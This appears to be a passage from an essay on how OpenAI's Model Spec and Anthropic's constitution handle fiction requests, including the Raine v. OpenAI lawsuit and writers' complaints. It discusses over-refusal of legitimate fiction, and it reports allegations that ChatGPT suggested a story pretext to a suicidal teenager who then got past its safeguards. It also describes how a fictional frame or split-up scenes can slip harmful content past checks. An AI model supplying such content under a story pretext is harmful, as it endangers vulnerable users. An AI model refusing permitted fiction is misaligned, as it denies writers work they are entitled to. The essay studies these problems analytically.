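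OpenAI revises the Spec often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and clarified some of them in August 2026. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found many small edits but the same red lines and much the same approach. The October 2025 version has detailed rules that bear on fiction, though OpenAI may have reworded some of them since.

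OpenAI said of both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it. The rules therefore describe how the company wants its models to behave, and ChatGPT may behave differently.

### Three kinds of disallowed content

In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) divided disallowed content into three categories. A fictional frame makes a difference to only one of them.

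| Category | Main examples | Effect of a fictional frame |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | None |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for causing harm; private personal data | None |
| Sensitive | Erotica; extreme gore | Can make the content acceptable |

OpenAI's prohibited category contains only sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, "whether fictional or real". In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a story about a schoolboy and his teacher. The model should refuse, but it may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences with no sexual detail. OpenAI therefore bans the sexual content but still lets novelists address the subject. The ban covers more than the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to prohibit in 2002, when it protected images made without any real child, but a company may refuse to produce what the law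 permits. In a separate statement on child exploitation, OpenAI reports that some users have tried to get such material by presenting it as a story or a role-play.

The restricted category covers most usable content. OpenAI's example is a methamphetamine recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, which the model should not provide in any context, even in answer to a historical question. The model may give a general overview of the drug and its chemical components, which is about as much as *Breaking Bad* showed on screen.

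The one exception is restricted material that users supply themselves. The model may translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar, as long as it adds nothing and does not repair faulty instructions. OpenAI reasons that such help adds little risk because the user already has the material. A novelist could paste in a chapter containing a real method and have the prose tidied up. Judge Gregory made a similar argument about bomb-making instructions that anyone could find in a library. But OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to privacy, and the model should not look up someone's private details even if they are available online.

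Sensitive content is the only category in which a fictional context can make otherwise restricted material acceptable. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should avoid erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model should write it without explicit detail and tell the user that it has done so. The example suggests that asking for a story doesn't by itself create an artistic context, so a writer could fairly wonder what would. OpenAI added that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts.

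Some of OpenAI's other rules concern attitudes. The model must not create content praising extremist groups that promote violence, though it may discuss them critically or factually in news, history or education. OpenAI does not mention fiction among these contexts. In one of its examples of a wrong response, the model says it does not endorse the group and then writes a recruiting pamphlet. The disclaimer makes no difference because a recruiter can cut it off and hand out the rest. A recruiter's speech in a novel would be a harder case. A novel about radicalisation might need a speech persuasive enough to explain why a young man joins, but such a speech, like Dennis's lines, might also work on real people.

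### When the wording changes the answer

OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 Spec that the model "may provide information that it would refuse to provide in a different framing". The model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting, but if a shopkeeper asks which methods to look out for, it should list some, even though a thief could use the list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but thinks it would be impractical to withhold everything that somebody might misuse. It treats a thief's use of the list as misuse by a person, whose account it can act against.

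OpenAI specifies, however, that the answer to the shopkeeper should list the methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out. The frame therefore changes whether the model discusses shoplifting at all, but not the ban on detailed instructions. If models followed this rule exactly, they would respond to a fictional frame in much the same way, writing the scene and leaving out the working steps.

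A frame can also make the answer stricter. In another example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should do the calculation and add a short safety note. If the user asks for the same volume in order to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. The formula is in school textbooks, so the user could easily find the answer without the model. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has announced a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. This reason concerns the attitude that helping would express, so it would apply even if the help were worthless.

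When the user's purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions. The model should never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse, though a human expert often would. A swindler can easily claim to be a novelist, so asking would delay honest writers without stopping swindlers.

It is unclear which of these rules applies to Dennis's call. A full script might count as detailed, actionable help with a crime. But OpenAI mentions scamming as a misuse that is hard to address through the model's behaviour, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards, and it relies mainly on other measures against such misuse. That approach is reasonable for an ordinary sales email, which is a scam only if the seller has nothing to sell, but it is less convincing for a script that answers every doubt an old woman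 might raise about sending her savings to a stranger.

The rules are stricter about pretence when a model can act. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or someone describes it as one. The rule has an exception for explicit instructions, so someone with enough authority over the model could presumably still tell it that nothing is real.

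### Lies, harm and Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats fiction first as a matter of honesty. Its honesty standard rules out even the white lies that many people consider polite, but it applies only to sincere assertions, in which Claude itself puts forward a claim as true. Claude can still write fiction because the standard does not cover performative assertions, which both sides know do not directly express Claude's own views. Examples include a persuasive essay that a user has asked for, a list of counterarguments and a part in a role-play.

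This is close to Searle's account of pretended assertion. Claude would not be lying if it wrote Dennis's lines for a novelist, just as Iris Murdoch was not lying when she described an officer in a Dublin garden. The distinction between pretending and lying depends on both sides recognising the performance, so Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character with another name.

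Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts. They do not determine whether Claude should help a user with a task that involves deception, such as writing a research report on manipulation or setting up a scam. Anthropic leaves that decision to the part of the constitution about avoiding harm, which can rule out a scene even when writing it would not be dishonest.

Anthropic mostly asks Claude to weigh potential harms against benefits, including creative ones. The considerations include how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether the information is freely available, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else who chose to cause it. Anthropic recognises that stories may need to explore subjects such as abuse and violence from complicated points of view. It also warns that people can use a creative project as a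 shield, and leaves Claude to weigh the value of the work against that possibility.

A few prohibitions are absolute. For instance, Claude should never generate sexual material involving children or give serious help to people trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever reason the user offers. The two companies' rules are nearly the same in these cases. In less clear-cut cases, OpenAI relies more on written categories and Anthropic more on judgment. Mowshowitz describes this as a contrast between rules of action and an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 Spec may have widened it.

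Categories are more predictable than judgment, which helps a novelist who wants to know in advance whether a chapter is acceptable. But they work badly for material that nobody foresaw. A model that uses its judgment can recognise that a poisoning scene teaches nothing about how to poison someone, though a well-told story might also sway that judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' moral verdicts changed most with wording in unclear cases, and most of the requests left to Claude's judgment are unclear.

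### What a story tells the model about the user

For uncertain cases, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and ask which response would be best for the whole group. Because many people send similar messages, a decision about one of them works more like a policy than an individual choice. Some information is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. Other information is so harmless, or so valuable, that Claude should provide it even if most senders have bad intentions.

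The exercise also shows how strong a fictional frame is as evidence. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a model for the full text of a call like Dennis's. Twenty intend to use it on somebody. Of the other 980, 300 say they want it for a story, and the rest might be training bank staff, warning their parents or just curious.

At first, only one of the 20 swindlers thinks of mentioning a story. Of the 301 requests with a fictional frame, one is harmful, or 0.3%. The rate for all requests is 2%, so a mention of a story is a good reason to trust the user. Then word spreads that the frame works, and 18 of the swindlers use it. Now 18 of the 318 framed requests are harmful, or 5.7%.

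| Swindlers who mention a story | Harmful share of requests with the frame | Harmful share of requests without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 6 of 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 18 of 20 | 5.7% | 0.3% |

The script is the same in the first row and the last. It would work just as well on an old woman, and the 300 writers are as honest as before. Mentioning a story was reassuring only because swindlers did it less often than other people. About 31% of the harmless users mention one, so it stops being reassuring once roughly six of the 20 swindlers do too.

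A developer might react by refusing requests that mention a story. This would turn away 300 writers to stop 18 swindlers, who could drop the fictional frame and ask another way. If they did, a mention of a story would be reassuring again, and there would be a case for accepting such requests until the swindlers noticed and went back to using the frame. Any rule that favors requests with a label anyone can add gives people a reason to add it. OpenAI makes a similar point about political persuasion. If the model agreed to write tailored arguments for users who ask it to change their own minds, anyone could get arguments to use on someone else by pretending to be that person.

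What the model should do depends on how bad the harm would be, as well as on these percentages. A risk of 0.3% would be far too high for a method of spreading a disease, but 5.7% might be acceptable for the plot of a bank robbery. Real developers also don't know how many of their users are lying. Evidence that is harder to fake would be more useful than a label. For example, a user who has spent a month revising 20 chapters with the model probably didn't do it for one phone call.

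### Judging the answer instead of the request

*Safe completions*, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, relies less on guessing who is asking. Yuan and colleagues developed it to replace the older choice between full compliance and outright refusal, and they train the model on the safety of its answer. Training penalizes answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches. Among safe answers, it rewards the more helpful ones more. A helpful answer can give users what they asked for or, if that would be unsafe, explain what the model cannot provide and offer a safe alternative.

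In OpenAI's firework example, the older model o3 answered the question about ignition in full. GPT-5 withheld the specific figures but offered general guidance.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 and ran a controlled experiment that trained otherwise similar models by the two methods. In both comparisons, safe completions made the answers safer, especially when a request had both innocent and harmful uses. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were considerably more helpful. The controlled experiment is the stronger evidence because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

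Both comparisons grouped requests by apparent intent, so they do not show how well the method works on stories, though in principle it should suit them. The model can write Dennis's scene so that readers feel the old woman's doubts giving way, but leave out most of what he says to overcome them. Writers then get their scene while swindlers get little they can use, so it hardly matters whether one or 18 of the people with a fictional frame are swindlers.

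The method depends on how well answers are judged during training. A judge that is good at spotting numbered instructions may miss the same instructions when a character gives them over dinner. Judging the answer would then have the same weakness as judging the request. A swindler could also ask for the call one doubt at a time, in a series of short scenes that each look harmless. Anthropic gives this as another reason for Claude to think about policies, since people may split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

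The safe alternatives a model offers are not always useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb. The model declines, then offers to explain how engineers in safe fields think about the remote activation of a spherical device, which seems unlikely to help anyone. An offer to write the scene from the point of view of the officer who finds the bomb would be more useful to a thriller writer.

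### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. ChatGPT often answered his questions by urging him to seek help. But according to the allegations, which The New York Times reported when the family sued, it also told him that it could provide information about suicide for writing or world-building, and he then got round its safeguards by saying that his questions were for a story.

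If this is right, the model itself suggested the pretext. A rule that makes information available to writers is easy to exploit once the model has explained it to someone it has just refused. The person in danger was also the user himself. Concern that a reader might misuse a novel is usually about some stranger among thousands, but here there was only one reader, and by his parents' account he had already said a great deal about his state of mind.

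Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts doesn't take them back by later mentioning a story. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, published after the family sued, reflects this principle in its guidance that the model should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests that the user's life is in danger, even if the user hasn't stated any intention. In one example, a user writes about losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the apparent danger and not direct the user to a shop. A fictional frame ought to be even weaker evidence of safety after a conversation like the one the Raines describe.

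The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). Ending them may not have been right, however. OpenAI's 2025 rules on mental health barred the model from ever quitting such a conversation, presumably because a person in distress may take that as another rejection. A model can stay in the conversation and still refuse to continue the supposed story.

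OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protective measures. The 100 messages bear on what caused his death, but they don't rebut the complaint about the story, because a model can urge someone to get help and also supply what it should have withheld.

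The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The case against the publisher of *Hit Man* depended on the publisher's concession that it had meant to help murderers, but strict liability for a defective design does not require the maker to have intended harm. If a court accepts that this kind of liability can apply to a chatbot's design, safeguards that fail when a user mentions a story could count as a defect.

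No court had ruled on these allegations by March 2026, when the online encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI* described the suit as ongoing in San Francisco County Superior Court. OpenAI had given the court the chat transcripts under seal. In a December update, the company said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest (OpenAI, 2025). Both sides' accounts of the story's role remain allegations until the court has examined the full conversations.

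### Different rules for adults and teenagers

Three weeks after the Raines sued, Altman set out different rules for adults and teenagers in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. By default, ChatGPT should not tell anyone how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts one. It should not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing.

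The rule for adults allows a story to depict suicide but not to describe a usable method. A reader can understand why a character dies and what it does to her family without learning anything practical. The rule for teenagers withholds the depiction as well. Since the adult version is already supposed to exclude usable content, the added restriction is probably there because a story about suicide can affect a vulnerable reader through its outlook, for instance by presenting death as a relief. Fiction does influence attitudes a little, and a chatbot would be writing the story for one reader, who may have asked for it because of how he feels.

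*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) has since added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to OpenAI's written rules. SQ Magazine reports that the restrictions also apply when a teenager presents a request as fictional or educational. To apply them, OpenAI has to know who is a teenager. In an October document on user safety, OpenAI (2025) described a system that would predict whether a user is under 18 and direct younger users to a version with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Altman wrote that, when in doubt, the company would treat the user as a minor.

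Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. The company acknowledges in Claude's constitution that Claude may still encounter minors, for example through other companies' products, and asks Claude to use sensible judgment without guessing someone's age from flimsy evidence.

An age limit is harder to evade than a rule that makes an exception for fiction, because a user can't change an age prediction based on months of conversations by adding a sentence about a novel. But age is a crude measure of who needs protecting. A 40-year-old in despair may be in more danger than a 16-year-old writing for a school magazine, and the adult rule protects the 40-year-old only if the model detects the despair. The teenage rule bars the subject from every story, so the model also can't help a student who wants to write about a friend who died, though she may need to write about it more than most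 adults do.

### Writers' complaints

Many writers think the models are far too cautious. One user started a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, to demand an adult mode for age-verified users and an end to "sterilizing art". The user complained that ChatGPT had said explicit content would never be allowed, although Altman had announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to get erotica. A chatbot's prediction is poor evidence of its maker's future policy, but the user also asked what counted as erotica, and the 2025 Spec did not make this clear.

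The complaint in the thread's title is fair, although one angry thread cannot show how often models refuse legitimate fiction, and developers' own tests suggest that over-refusal is rare overall. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised the freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", and a refusal feels arbitrary when the published rules allow the scene. Koenitz and colleagues had a similar experience when Anthropic's system blocked their harmless puzzles. Anthropic lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an over-cautious model, along with needless warnings and unrequested moralising.

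Counting these refusals understates the harm they do. A crime novelist who asks for help with a scene and gets a lecture may decide the subject is off limits and drop it. Others will learn which phrases get a request accepted. Honest writers will then use the same phrases as dishonest ones, making it even harder for the model to tell them apart.

Safe completions could reduce refusals but create a less visible problem. A writer who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. If the model quietly writes a blander villain, she may conclude that it writes badly or that her idea was dull. OpenAI's train story handles this well because the model says, before the story begins, that it has left out the explicit detail. A model writing Dennis's call could likewise tell the novelist that it has kept his charm and the old woman's hesitation but skipped some of his answers. She could then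 write them herself if the scene needs them.
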